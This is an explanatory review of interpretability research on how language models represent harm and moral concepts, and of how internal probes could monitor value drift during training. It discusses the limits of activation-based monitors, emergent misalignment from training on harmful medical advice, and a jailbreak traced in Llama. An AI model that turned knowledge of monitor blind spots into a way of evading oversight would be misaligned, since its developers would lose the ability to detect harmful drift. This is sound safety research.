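# Moral concepts inside language models: finding harm detectors and using them to monitor value drift during training

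## What is a moral concept inside a language model, and how could it drift?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then transforms these lists in many steps to compute a probability for every possible next token. Some of the intermediate numbers differ systematically between texts that describe harm and texts that do not. Researchers can measure these differences, and they are increasingly studying whether developers could use the measurements during training to detect changes in a model's values. Most of this work is from 2025 and 2026.

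*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies to behave in particular ways, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown, and "disposition drift" for any change in those tendencies. Value drift is a change in the values that the behaviour expresses, and the term doesn't imply that the model has feelings. Representational drift is a change in the model's internal numbers. It may or may not come with value drift, and most of the difficulty of the subject lies in telling whether it does.

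### From tokens to checkpoints

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have several dozen layers of computation. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains this design to psychologists. In every layer, the model computes an internal state for each position in the text. Each state can depend on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The model's answer comes from the final layer's state at the last position. If a prompt contains a story followed by a question, information about the story can therefore reach the answer only through the positions that follow the story.

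An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. In a mid-sized model, it has about four thousand entries. Each layer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the activation instead of overwriting it, information from early layers stays available to later ones.

A model's activations change with every text, but its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer computes, change only in training. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training. Running the same text through a series of checkpoints therefore shows how training has changed the activations.

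*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that went through the usual training stages. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Midtraining added 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering material, and a shorter stage on long documents followed. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave dependably as an assistant. Post-training is meant to fix that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The resulting model is called an instruct model.

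For the 32-billion-parameter version, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in the midtraining mix, so the "base" model had already trained on some instructions before post-training began. This matters when attributing differences between "base" and "instruct" to post-training. The team also released intermediate checkpoints, so researchers can study when a concept forms as well as whether the finished model has it.

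### Concepts as directions

An activation with four thousand entries is a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts which a person could name correspond to directions in that space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) takes furriness as its example: the further an activation lies along the furriness direction, the more strongly the model represents its input, at that layer, as something furry. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) names harmfulness as another candidate and writes an activation as

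$$h = b + \alpha_1 v_1 + \alpha_2 v_2 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each $v$ is a direction of length 1 that is nearly perpendicular to the others, and each $\alpha$ is the amount of one concept in the text. We can estimate the amount of harm by taking the dot product of the activation and the harm direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

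Researchers look for concepts in directions rather than in single neurons because single neurons often respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the evidence for this. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using directions that are almost perpendicular. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Because these directions overlap slightly, a reading along the harm direction will usually include a little of other concepts, which is called interference.

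*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in what they count as the same representation. Whether a concept has drifted therefore depends on which version is used, because drift means that two representations are no longer the same. A direction is also specific to one layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) followed 17 types of concept through 29 model architectures and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the band of layers in which the concept takes shape. The average cosine between the two directions was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. So "the harm direction" is shorthand for the harm direction of a particular model at a particular layer.

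The search for a moral direction began with smaller models such as BERT, an early transformer, which Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?" and found the axis along which the resulting sentence vectors varied most. Scores along that axis correlated at 0.78 and 0.79 with the yes-or-no answers of two groups of people, although the axis accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the vectors. With randomly chosen verbs, the correlation was moderate at best. Eating meat also scored as badly as stealing on the axis, but the online participants did not rate it that badly. Schramowski and colleagues said they were not trying to show that such systems "understand" morality. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) extended the work to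 chat models. They measured honesty, morality and power-seeking from the activations, and they also altered the activations to change what the model wrote. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), describes the field in terms of these two steps, reading activations and altering them.

### Representing harm, using the representation, caring about harm

Suppose a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, sorts harmful texts from harmless ones almost perfectly. This shows that the model *represents* harm, in the sense that its activations carry enough information to tell the texts apart. It doesn't support the stronger claims that the model knows what harm is or wants to avoid it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. The activations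 may contain the information even if nothing later in the network depends on it.

A probe can detect a concept almost perfectly even when the model doesn't use that concept in its judgments. In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz rewrote 100 moral dilemmas from two fictional worlds, describing each event once sympathetically and once in condemning terms. They gave both versions to the base and instruct models of Gemma-3-4B and measured the verdict as the difference between the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". In the base model, a probe could tell which version the model had read with 92% accuracy, but the rewriting moved the verdict by only 0.04, which was not statistically significant. In the instruct model, the probe reached 97% accuracy and the verdict moved by 12.18. The study tested moral framing rather than harm itself, but the same limitation applies to harm probes.

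Researchers have to intervene on a representation to show that a model *uses* it. Zou and colleagues describe four kinds of test, of which correlation is the weakest. The others are manipulation (strengthen or suppress the activity and see whether the output changes), termination (remove it and see what the model loses) and recovery (put it back and see whether the ability returns). They tried several ways of finding a direction for utility, meaning which of two situations is more pleasant. The direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, predicted the answer best but barely changed the model's output. A researcher who picks a direction by accuracy alone could easily choose that one.

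Interventions need controls too. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that removing the direction for one kind of moral concern from OLMo-2 7B damaged that concern more than the others, and more so at deeper layers. The paper calls these checks preliminary because they included no comparison with random directions, and tampering with any stable direction might do some damage.

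The third claim, that the model *cares* about avoiding harm, is testable only as a claim about behaviour. Roughly, it means that the model avoids harm across many situations, including those where doing so requires giving up something else and nobody has raised the subject. Showing that the model uses a representation of harm does not establish this, since a model that writes a convincing threat presumably uses one too. Zou and colleagues ran an immorality indicator on an uncensored chat model. It activated where the output raised the possibility of threatening children with a firearm, but also on the words "use the gun" in benign output, so they suggested that it may not track intent, if there is any.

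### Why look inside at all

Even if only behaviour can settle whether a model avoids harm, testing behaviour is a compute-heavy way to watch for drift. At every checkpoint, the model has to write many answers and a second model has to grade them. Kaplan calculated that the smallest shift a set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. On the models with more variable answers, catching a 5-point shift toward self-interested behaviour would take 50 to 140 separate questions, each in six wordings. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) instead feed the model 115 neutral prompts and record one activation per prompt, before it writes anything. Finding the directions and calibrating the monitor takes additional computation, but mostly at the start.

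A change may also not show in the model's answers yet, or may not show in the setting the test uses. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. This model can reason in writing before it answers. With reasoning on, the model trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, but its internal readings had moved steadily with the harmful share. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest 30 percentage points less often.

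This is the best argument here for internal monitoring, but it is a little weaker than it first sounds. Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning switched off, and the behaviour had visibly changed in that setting, so a behavioural test there would also have caught the drift. The experiment shows only that a default behavioural test can miss a real change that an internal reading detects. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase, readings and behaviour moved together. Internal readings also require access to the activations, which outside evaluators of closed models do not have.

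### Level, direction and readout

When an internal reading moves, several different things may have happened. The simplest is a change of level. Nghiem and colleagues fix a direction $d$ before fine-tuning starts. At checkpoint $k$ they average the activations for their neutral prompts, written $\bar{h}^{(k)}$, and compute

$$s^{(k)} = \bar{h}^{(k)} \cdot d, \qquad \Delta s^{(k)} = s^{(k)} - s^{(0)}$$

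The difference $\Delta s$ measures how far the model has moved along a fixed direction. But training can also rotate the concept's direction, so that harmful and harmless texts differ along another axis, and it can change the readout, which is how strongly later layers respond to the direction. An invented model with two-dimensional activations shows all three changes at once.

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
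|---|---|---|
| Average activation, harmful texts | (3, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Average activation, harmless texts | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Average activation, neutral prompts | (1, 2) | (1.6, 2.5) |
| Vector that later layers read | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |

Before fine-tuning, the harmful average minus the harmless average is (2, 0). Scaling this difference to length 1 gives the harm direction, (1, 0). The neutral prompts' level along this direction rises by 0.6, from 1 before fine-tuning to 1.6 after.

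We can also recompute the direction from the fine-tuned model. The difference between the averages is now (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, so the new direction is (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine with the old direction is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. Measured along the old direction, the gap between harmful and harmless texts shrinks from 2 to 1.5, even though the distance between their averages has grown from 2 to 2.5. But if we recompute the direction at every checkpoint, the level of the neutral prompts appears to jump from 1 to 2.96, mostly because we are measuring along a different direction.

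Finally, the readout can change. The vector that later layers read starts at (0, 1), perpendicular to the harm direction. Harmful and harmless texts both score 1 on it, so harm is represented but later layers don't use it. After fine-tuning, the vector is (0.8, 0.6). Its alignment with the original harm direction has risen from 0 to 0.8, and harmful and harmless texts now score 4.2 and 1.8. But the new averages would have scored 3 and 1 even if the vector had stayed at (0, 1), because the harm direction also turned toward it. Later layers can therefore start using a concept after a change in the readout vector, the concept's direction, or both.

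Real models show the same ambiguity. In Gemma-3-4B, the cosine between the framing direction and the vector that favours "Yes" over "No" was 0.04 in the base model and 0.31 in the instruct model, at the same layer. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changed how the model reads out the framing, though they also describe the framing direction as rotating toward the judgment. The cosine does not show how much each of the two vectors moved. Konrad and colleagues do not compare directions across checkpoints, because two checkpoints may use differently rotated coordinates.

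That worry looks too strong when the two models are a base model and its own fine-tuned version. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared directions before and after post-training and found that the direction for truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B was highly similar. If post-training had arbitrarily rotated the coordinates, the two directions would not have matched. The direction for refusing requests did differ. Since the truthfulness direction barely changed in the same model, this difference is more likely a real change in the concept than an artefact of the coordinates.

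None of these changes amounts to value drift on its own, because fine-tuning also changes much that is unrelated to its purpose. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used a second network to break activations into separate features and found that, after training on school mathematics problems, half of the features that flipped at an early layer encoded content unrelated to the task. Nghiem and colleagues found a similar problem when monitoring for emergent misalignment (broadly harmful behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples). In Llama and Gemma models, training on harmless mathematics and training on harmful medical advice shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, as measured by their monitor, and differed only in how far. The size of a shift is therefore hard to interpret without measuring how far harmless training moves the same model.

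## How is a harm detector found inside a network?

The most direct way to find a harm detector is to compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless texts. Researchers also train probes without labels, search the features of a sparse autoencoder, and look for individual neurons or chains of components. These methods rely on different definitions of a harm detector, so two of them can find different things in the same model.

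### Directions from matched texts

The supervised method starts with pairs of texts that differ in harmfulness and as little else as possible. *From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) uses pairs such as "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and the same sentence with "model" in place of "bomb". Both sentences have the same length and grammar, so neither can explain a difference in the activations. But a direction from this one pair would also pick up explosions and warfare, which "bomb" suggests along with harm. Averaging over many pairs on different subjects removes most of these other associations.

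The choice of comparison text also affects the direction. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Part of the study compares scenarios in which someone violates one of these foundations with scenarios in which someone only breaks a social convention. The resulting direction should leave out what the two kinds of scenario share, such as the fact that someone is misbehaving.

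Each text produces one activation per token, but the method needs one per text. Yu and colleagues use the last token's activation, the only one that can depend on the whole text. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a way to find a refusal direction using activations from the end of the user's instruction, just before the model starts to answer. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) average the activations of all the tokens. Averaging can hide a brief harmful passage. If the activations of 5 tokens in a 500-token text shift by 10 units, the average shifts by only 0.1.

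The simplest direction is the difference of means, as in the earlier worked example. With harmful texts $A$, harmless texts $B$ and one activation $h$ for each text, it is

$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A} h_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B} h_j, \qquad \hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad s(h) = \hat v\cdot h$$

where $s(h)$ is the harm score of a new text. A trained linear probe instead searches for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

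$$p(\text{harmful}\mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

as close as possible to 1 on harmful texts and 0 on harmless ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an activation has two entries. The topic of the text adds the same random amount $n$ to both, and harm adds 2 to the first. Harmful texts then have activations $(2+n,\ n)$ and harmless ones $(n,\ n)$. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, and a reading along it still contains the noise $n$. A trained probe will find a direction close to $(1, -1)$, which cancels the noise and separates the texts perfectly. But adding $(1, -1)$ to an activation also lowers the second entry, which harm doesn't affect. This may partly explain why, in the experiment by Zou and colleagues, the direction from logistic regression predicted best yet barely changed the model's output.

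Researchers usually repeat the procedure at every layer and use a validation set to choose one. In Qwen3-4B, the single-layer probes of Jiao and colleagues did best in the middle layers, with an F1 of around 79%. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a detector flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.) The last layer did worse, probably because its activations are used to predict the next word.

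The detector should finally be tested on texts that played no part in any of these choices. With 4,000 entries per activation and only a few hundred texts, a linear probe can nearly always separate its own training texts perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled. Texts from another source make a harder test. Yu and colleagues built their directions from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. In seven base models, all 35 directions had an AUROC above 0.55, where AUROC is the chance that a random positive post scores above a random negative one. That threshold is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They also reported each direction at the layer that best separated the Reddit posts, which inflates the scores a little.

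### Probing without labels

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method from 2022, trains a probe without telling it which statements are true. The researcher adds "Yes" to a statement, then "No", and records an activation for each version. The probe turns these into two scores, $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$, and training minimises

$$L = \big(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\big)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

The first term is smallest when the scores add up to 1, as they should if "Yes" and "No" are opposites. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1, so the second term pushes the smaller score toward 0. The formula gives the same value for scores of 0.9 and 0.1 as for 0.1 and 0.9, so someone still has to look at labelled examples to find out which end of the scale means agreement.

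Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended this to harm. They paired each safe statement with a harmful opposite and added "Yes" and "No" to both. Writing $a^{+}, a^{-}$ for the scores of the safe statement and $b^{+}, b^{-}$ for those of the harmful one, their two measures are

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a^{+}-b^{-})^2 + (a^{-}-b^{+})^2\big]\cdot \text{sign}(a^{+}-b^{+})\cdot \text{sign}(b^{-}-a^{-})$$

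$$CI = a^{+}b^{+} + a^{-}b^{-}$$

Polar consistency (PC) measures whether saying yes to the safe statement scores the same as saying no to its harmful opposite, as it should. PC is close to zero when the scores match, and negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions give different statements the higher score. The contradiction index (CI) is high when the probe scores both statements as agreed, or both as rejected. If the "Yes" versions score 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and the "No" versions score the complements, CI is 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are instead 0.85 and 0.88, CI is 0.77. CI is necessary because a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything gets a perfect PC of 0, but a CI of 0.5.

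Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. The probe distinguished safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but in only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. At 75% accuracy, the median CI in the larger models was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of a probe that has learned nothing. So the scores can fall on the correct side of the threshold even when they are far from the clean opposition the method is designed to find.

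The control for negation is the best part of the study. In one dataset, the statements in each pair differ by the word "not", as in the invented pair "Stealing is acceptable" and "Stealing is not acceptable". About half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones contain "not", so the word alone doesn't show which statements are harmful. Sadiekh and colleagues then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This should have made little difference if the probe had been relying on the other words in the sentence. In the larger models, the replacement changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average. Switching to a dataset that mixed negated and rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073.

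This is good evidence that the probe depends on what "not" does to the sentence, but weaker evidence that it detects harm, because the safe statements are also mostly the ones that people would call true or approve of, and CCS looks for agreement. A model could represent harm clearly and still have no consistent internal signal for agreeing with harmless claims.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

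A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a small number of parts:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(h)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this text. There are more features than entries in the activation, but training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero on any one token. This training does not target harm, so the researcher has to search for features related to harm afterwards.

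Yu and colleagues matched features to a moral concept by computing the cosine between each $d_i$ and the difference-of-means direction for that concept, then keeping the ten features with the highest cosine. A feature with a high cosine could in principle still fail to activate on moral texts, so they ran 50,000 web documents through the model and collected the passages that activated each feature most strongly, with 64 tokens on either side of the peak. GPT-5.1 wrote a short description of these passages, and people checked the descriptions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features close to the care direction included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress.

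Such a label describes the texts that activate a feature most strongly, which may not be typical of the texts it usually responds to. *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a preliminary report from the research group COAI, adds a check for labels on single neurons. A language model is given only the label and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to new texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses. Accurate labels were often narrower than a moral concept, for example harm toward vulnerable groups instead of harm in general.

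Even an accurate label is no evidence of how the model uses the signal. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the most active neurons on 54 moral prompts and found that about 5% of those neurons had ethics-related labels. They warn against concluding that ethics plays a small part in the answers, because neurons with other labels may contribute to the moral computation. Conversely, a highly ranked "ethics" neuron may have no effect on the answer.

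### Neurons

Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), whose neurons work on one position at a time. Jiao and colleagues look for "safety neurons" with a system called SIREN, though they apply the term to entries of the residual stream as well as to feed-forward neurons. At each layer, SIREN trains a probe on the averaged activation $x$ of each text, minimising

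$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i, \sigma(Wx_i)\big) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert_1$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. The last term charges for every weight in proportion to its size, which drives most weights to zero. SIREN ranks what remains and keeps the smallest set that holds a chosen share of the total weight. It then scales each layer by how well that layer's probe did, and a small nonlinear network makes the final decision from the selected neurons of all layers together.

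In Llama-3.2-1B, a share of 60% left 571 of 32,706 entries. The average F1 was 84.0% with these entries alone and 85.7% with no cut-off. Jiao and colleagues conclude that safety information is concentrated in a sparse subset of neurons. The result shows that 571 entries are enough to detect harm nearly as well as with no cut-off, but the other entries may contain the same information, because this kind of penalty tends to keep one of several entries that carry the same signal and drop the rest. The final network is also trained (it has 14 million parameters for Qwen3-4B), so some of the detecting may happen there and not in the language model. SIREN is a good detector, but these results do not establish that the language model itself uses the neurons SIREN selects.

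Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, start from what a neuron writes. They studied the ten basic values in Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence and power. Models answered 26,334 real user queries, once with no special instruction and once with a prompt to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each of the two conditions, the difference between the average activations of the two groups of answers is a "value vector". To trace these vectors to neurons, Han and colleagues use the fact that a feed-forward block adds up the contributions of its neurons:

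$$\Delta x = \sum_i \phi(x\cdot w_{\text{in},i})\, w_{\text{out},i}$$

The vector $w_{\text{in},i}$ determines what neuron $i$ responds to, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $w_{\text{out},i}$ is what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. One selection rule keeps the 15% of neurons whose $w_{\text{out},i}$ has the largest component in the plane of the two value vectors. This rule always selects 15%, so the number of value neurons is not a finding. The evidence for their role is that amplifying them made models express the value more. Neurons shared by both conditions often had the larger effect.

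The COAI report used matched statements, such as one in favour of helping strangers and one in favour of ignoring them. It counts a neuron as "moral" if it responds more to the moral statement in at least 55 to 60% of pairs and by a margin of about 0.005. These thresholds look too low to rule out chance, because with 100 pairs a neuron that responded at random would reach 55% about 18 times in 100, and a model has many thousands of neurons. This makes the report's intervention experiments more important. Setting care-related neurons to zero made some models' answers less empathetic, but the report gives no effect sizes. Strong interventions on sanctity neurons sometimes also damaged the grammar.

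### What a causal test can show

All of these methods produce only candidates, which researchers commonly test with three kinds of intervention.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What a clear effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds the direction: $h' = h + \alpha \hat v$ | The direction is sufficient to shift the output |
| Ablation | Removes it: $h' = h - (\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$ | The normal output depends on it |
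| Patching | Copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another | The copied part carries a difference that affects the output |

Steering cannot show that the model normally relies on the direction. Han and colleagues used steering to raise scores on a values questionnaire with a six-point scale. Scores rose by an average of 1.86 points with vectors from unprompted answers and 2.44 points with vectors from prompted answers. They had chosen the layer and strength on the same questionnaire, but the vectors also worked on written dilemmas. The vectors can therefore change the values the model expresses, but ablation is needed to test whether they also drive those values in ordinary answers.

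Ablation has the opposite weakness. It can understate a detector's importance, because the model may have a backup. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare. The model reads lists of characters instead of sentences, and it predicted 77% of people's choices. Goel and colleagues used the model's decisions to work out how much weight it gave each character, then searched one layer for neurons that encoded which group had the higher total weight. They found 45 out of 256, and a simple classifier could identify that group from them 95% of the time. Removing the 45 neurons lowered the model's agreement with the totals by only 1.2 percentage points, which is 8.3% of its advantage over always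 giving the more common answer. Removing random neurons had almost no effect, so the 45 neurons do contribute, but the model mostly reaches the same decisions without them.

An advantage of patching is that it inserts values the model really produces. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) applied it to 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Because testing every component exactly is slow, the study first used a quick approximation called attribution patching to choose the most promising attention heads, then patched those exactly. The two prompts in each pair have to match closely, or the patch will carry over differences other than harmfulness.

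Each of these tests needs a comparison with an arbitrary intervention of the same size. Chu and colleagues, for example, removed equal numbers of random heads and neurons and averaged the results over ten draws. A random direction is a weak control, because in a space of 4,000 dimensions it accounts on average for 1/4,000 of an activation's squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A much fairer control is a direction for an unrelated concept, along which activations vary about as much as along the tested direction.

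The output also has to stay coherent. Strong steering can make a model repeat itself, and a scoring rule based on certain words may still count the repetitive output as a success. Discarding unusable answers avoids this error but hides the damage, unless the researcher reports how many were discarded.

Finally, steering should not substantially reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Han and colleagues limited their steering strength so that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than 5 points. This rules out general damage, but not side effects closer to the concept. For example, a supposed "harm" direction could actually make every answer gloomier without lowering the model's score on chemistry questions.

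### How much of a circuit?

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines a circuit as a set of components and the interactions between them that together support a specific computation. A list of neurons is not a circuit by this definition because it leaves out the interactions. Most of the evidence on moral judgement consists of directions and neurons, even when a paper's title mentions circuits. The COAI report leaves circuit-level analysis to future work, and the 45 neurons from the Moral Machine model are all in one layer.

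Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, come closer, because they intervene on a connection. Their method, Convergent-Divergent Routing, compares utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, with deontology, which judges them by duties. Linear probes first identify attention heads that are informative about each framework. In the feed-forward blocks, the method then selects units whose input weights align with the output vector for the first token of the framework's name. A layer is a branch point if the frameworks share attention heads there but their sets of units, $C_U$ and $C_D$, overlap little:

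$$\frac{|C_U\cap C_D|}{|C_U\cup C_D|} < \tau$$

To favour utilitarianism, Yuan and colleagues recompute the units that belong only to deontology as if the shared heads were switched off, and leave the rest of the layer unchanged. They measured the effect by the probability of the word "utilitarianism" relative to "deontology" when the model named its framework. In Llama-2-7B, this share started at 62%, rose to 84% when they favoured utilitarianism, and fell to 20% when they favoured deontology. The results for Yi-1.5-6B were similar. In Vicuna-7B, favouring deontology lowered the share from 81% to 15%, but favouring utilitarianism also lowered it, to 61%. Yuan and colleagues call this a milder response, but the share moved in the wrong direction.

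Another problem is that the method picks units by their alignment with the frameworks' names and then measures how often the model produces those same names. It may therefore have found where the model chooses a word to describe its reasoning, rather than where it reasons. Yuan and colleagues report supporting results from human evaluation and a second set of dilemmas. These results make that explanation less likely but don't establish how the branch points work.

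For refusal, researchers have tested something more like a chain. Chu and colleagues looked for attention heads that attend more to the differing word when it is harmful:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[A(x_{\text{harm}})_{\text{last},t} - A(x_{\text{neut}})_{\text{last},t}\big]$$

Here $A_{\text{last},t}$ is the attention from the last token to the differing word at position $t$, averaged over prompt pairs. Further along, Chu and colleagues identified "safety neurons" and "refusal heads" by how strongly each writes along a refusal direction. Removing the detection heads weakened the refusal heads' output, and removing the safety neurons weakened it more. Some link between the safety neurons and the refusal heads was expected, because both were defined by the same refusal direction. The effect of removing the detection heads is more informative, because Chu and colleagues selected those heads by attention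 alone.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) examined the same pathway by patching. Patching feed-forward updates from a harmful prompt into a harmless one generally increased the evidence for refusal, and the reverse swap decreased it. The paper also describes a test of the connection between attention and feed-forward updates, in which the attention updates are patched and the original feed-forward updates are then restored in later layers. If the attention patch works by changing those later updates, restoring the originals should cancel its effect.

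The most detailed chains come from circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with a more interpretable network that imitates them, then graphs how much each feature contributes to the next. People used to interpret the features in these graphs by hand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *ADAG* and found groups of features behind a jailbreak that made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful advice.

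In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. One prompt spelled out the letters of "bomb" and asked how to make one. The graph traces a path from input to output: the letters activate features for bombs and weapons, which activate features for harmful requests and refusals, and these promote "I", the first word of the refusal. But the graph covers only one prompt and relies on an approximate copy of the model. It also ends in a refusal, which a model can produce without judging anything to be wrong.

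## Do models hold one moral concept or several?

Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgement has one basis or several. According to the Theory of Dyadic Morality, moral judgements are based largely on perceived harm, so someone who condemns flag burning sees it as hurting somebody. In Moral Foundations Theory, the five foundations are partly separate concerns, each tied to a different problem in human evolution. The theory also predicts that they form two groups. Care and fairness are "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" foundations, which hold groups together. In Yu and colleagues' summary, the human evidence falls between the two theories, because studies often recover several dimensions but the dimensions correlate.

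If a language model has a single moral concept, one harm detector may be enough to monitor it. But if it has several, a harm detector could miss a change in how the model treats loyalty or authority.

One test is to find a direction for each foundation and compare them. Nearly identical directions would suggest that the model has one moral concept. Nearly perpendicular directions would be only weak evidence of several, because texts about loyalty mention teams and countries while texts about sanctity mention bodies and temples, and a model will represent these topics differently even if it has only one moral concept. So finding a separate direction for each foundation doesn't refute the harm-based account.

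### Five directions in fourteen models

Yu and colleagues ran the broadest test, on the base and instruct versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from a standard set of one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They used GPT-5-mini to help expand the set to 1,325 scenarios, and 39 people rated the new ones about as wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). Average sentiment differed between moral foundations and was not always more negative than in the comparison scenarios about social conventions, so the five directions are unlikely to all be the same "negative text" direction.

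On the labelled Reddit posts, the team measured separation as the average distance by which the scores of one group would have to move to match those of the other, divided by the typical spread within a group. In the base models, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a separation of $d$ corresponds to

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

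where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The range of 0.16 to 0.71 then corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.55 to 0.69. Authority had the highest median AUROC, 0.61, and loyalty the lowest, 0.56.

These values show that directions built from artificial scenarios carry some information about real online posts. The values are much too low for labelling single posts, but a small difference can still be useful when averaged over thousands of texts. They also don't show that the models represent loyalty poorly, because directions built from simple scenarios may not transfer well to messy posts. Training a probe on the posts themselves would help to distinguish poor representation from poor transfer.

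Reporting each direction only at its best layer is a bigger problem, because it leaves out the layers where the posts scored on the wrong side. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the posts scored on the wrong side in 33% of layers, averaged over the foundations. With a direction unrelated to the posts, they would do so in about half. The best-layer result makes the directions look more reliable than they are in this model.

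The team also broke the directions into sparse autoencoder features. In the Llama models, the closest features matched the moral directions best in the middle layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the match was good in early and late layers and worse in between. The authority features included ones for role hierarchies and official guidelines, but several labels look more like topics than moral concerns. One "authority" feature responds to mentions of assistants and their job titles, and one "fairness" feature to the quality of scientific studies. The paper cites one feature as an example of emotional distress but describes the same feature in its feature list as one for organisational management. The search found no high-confidence loyalty features, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the limited sample of web documents.

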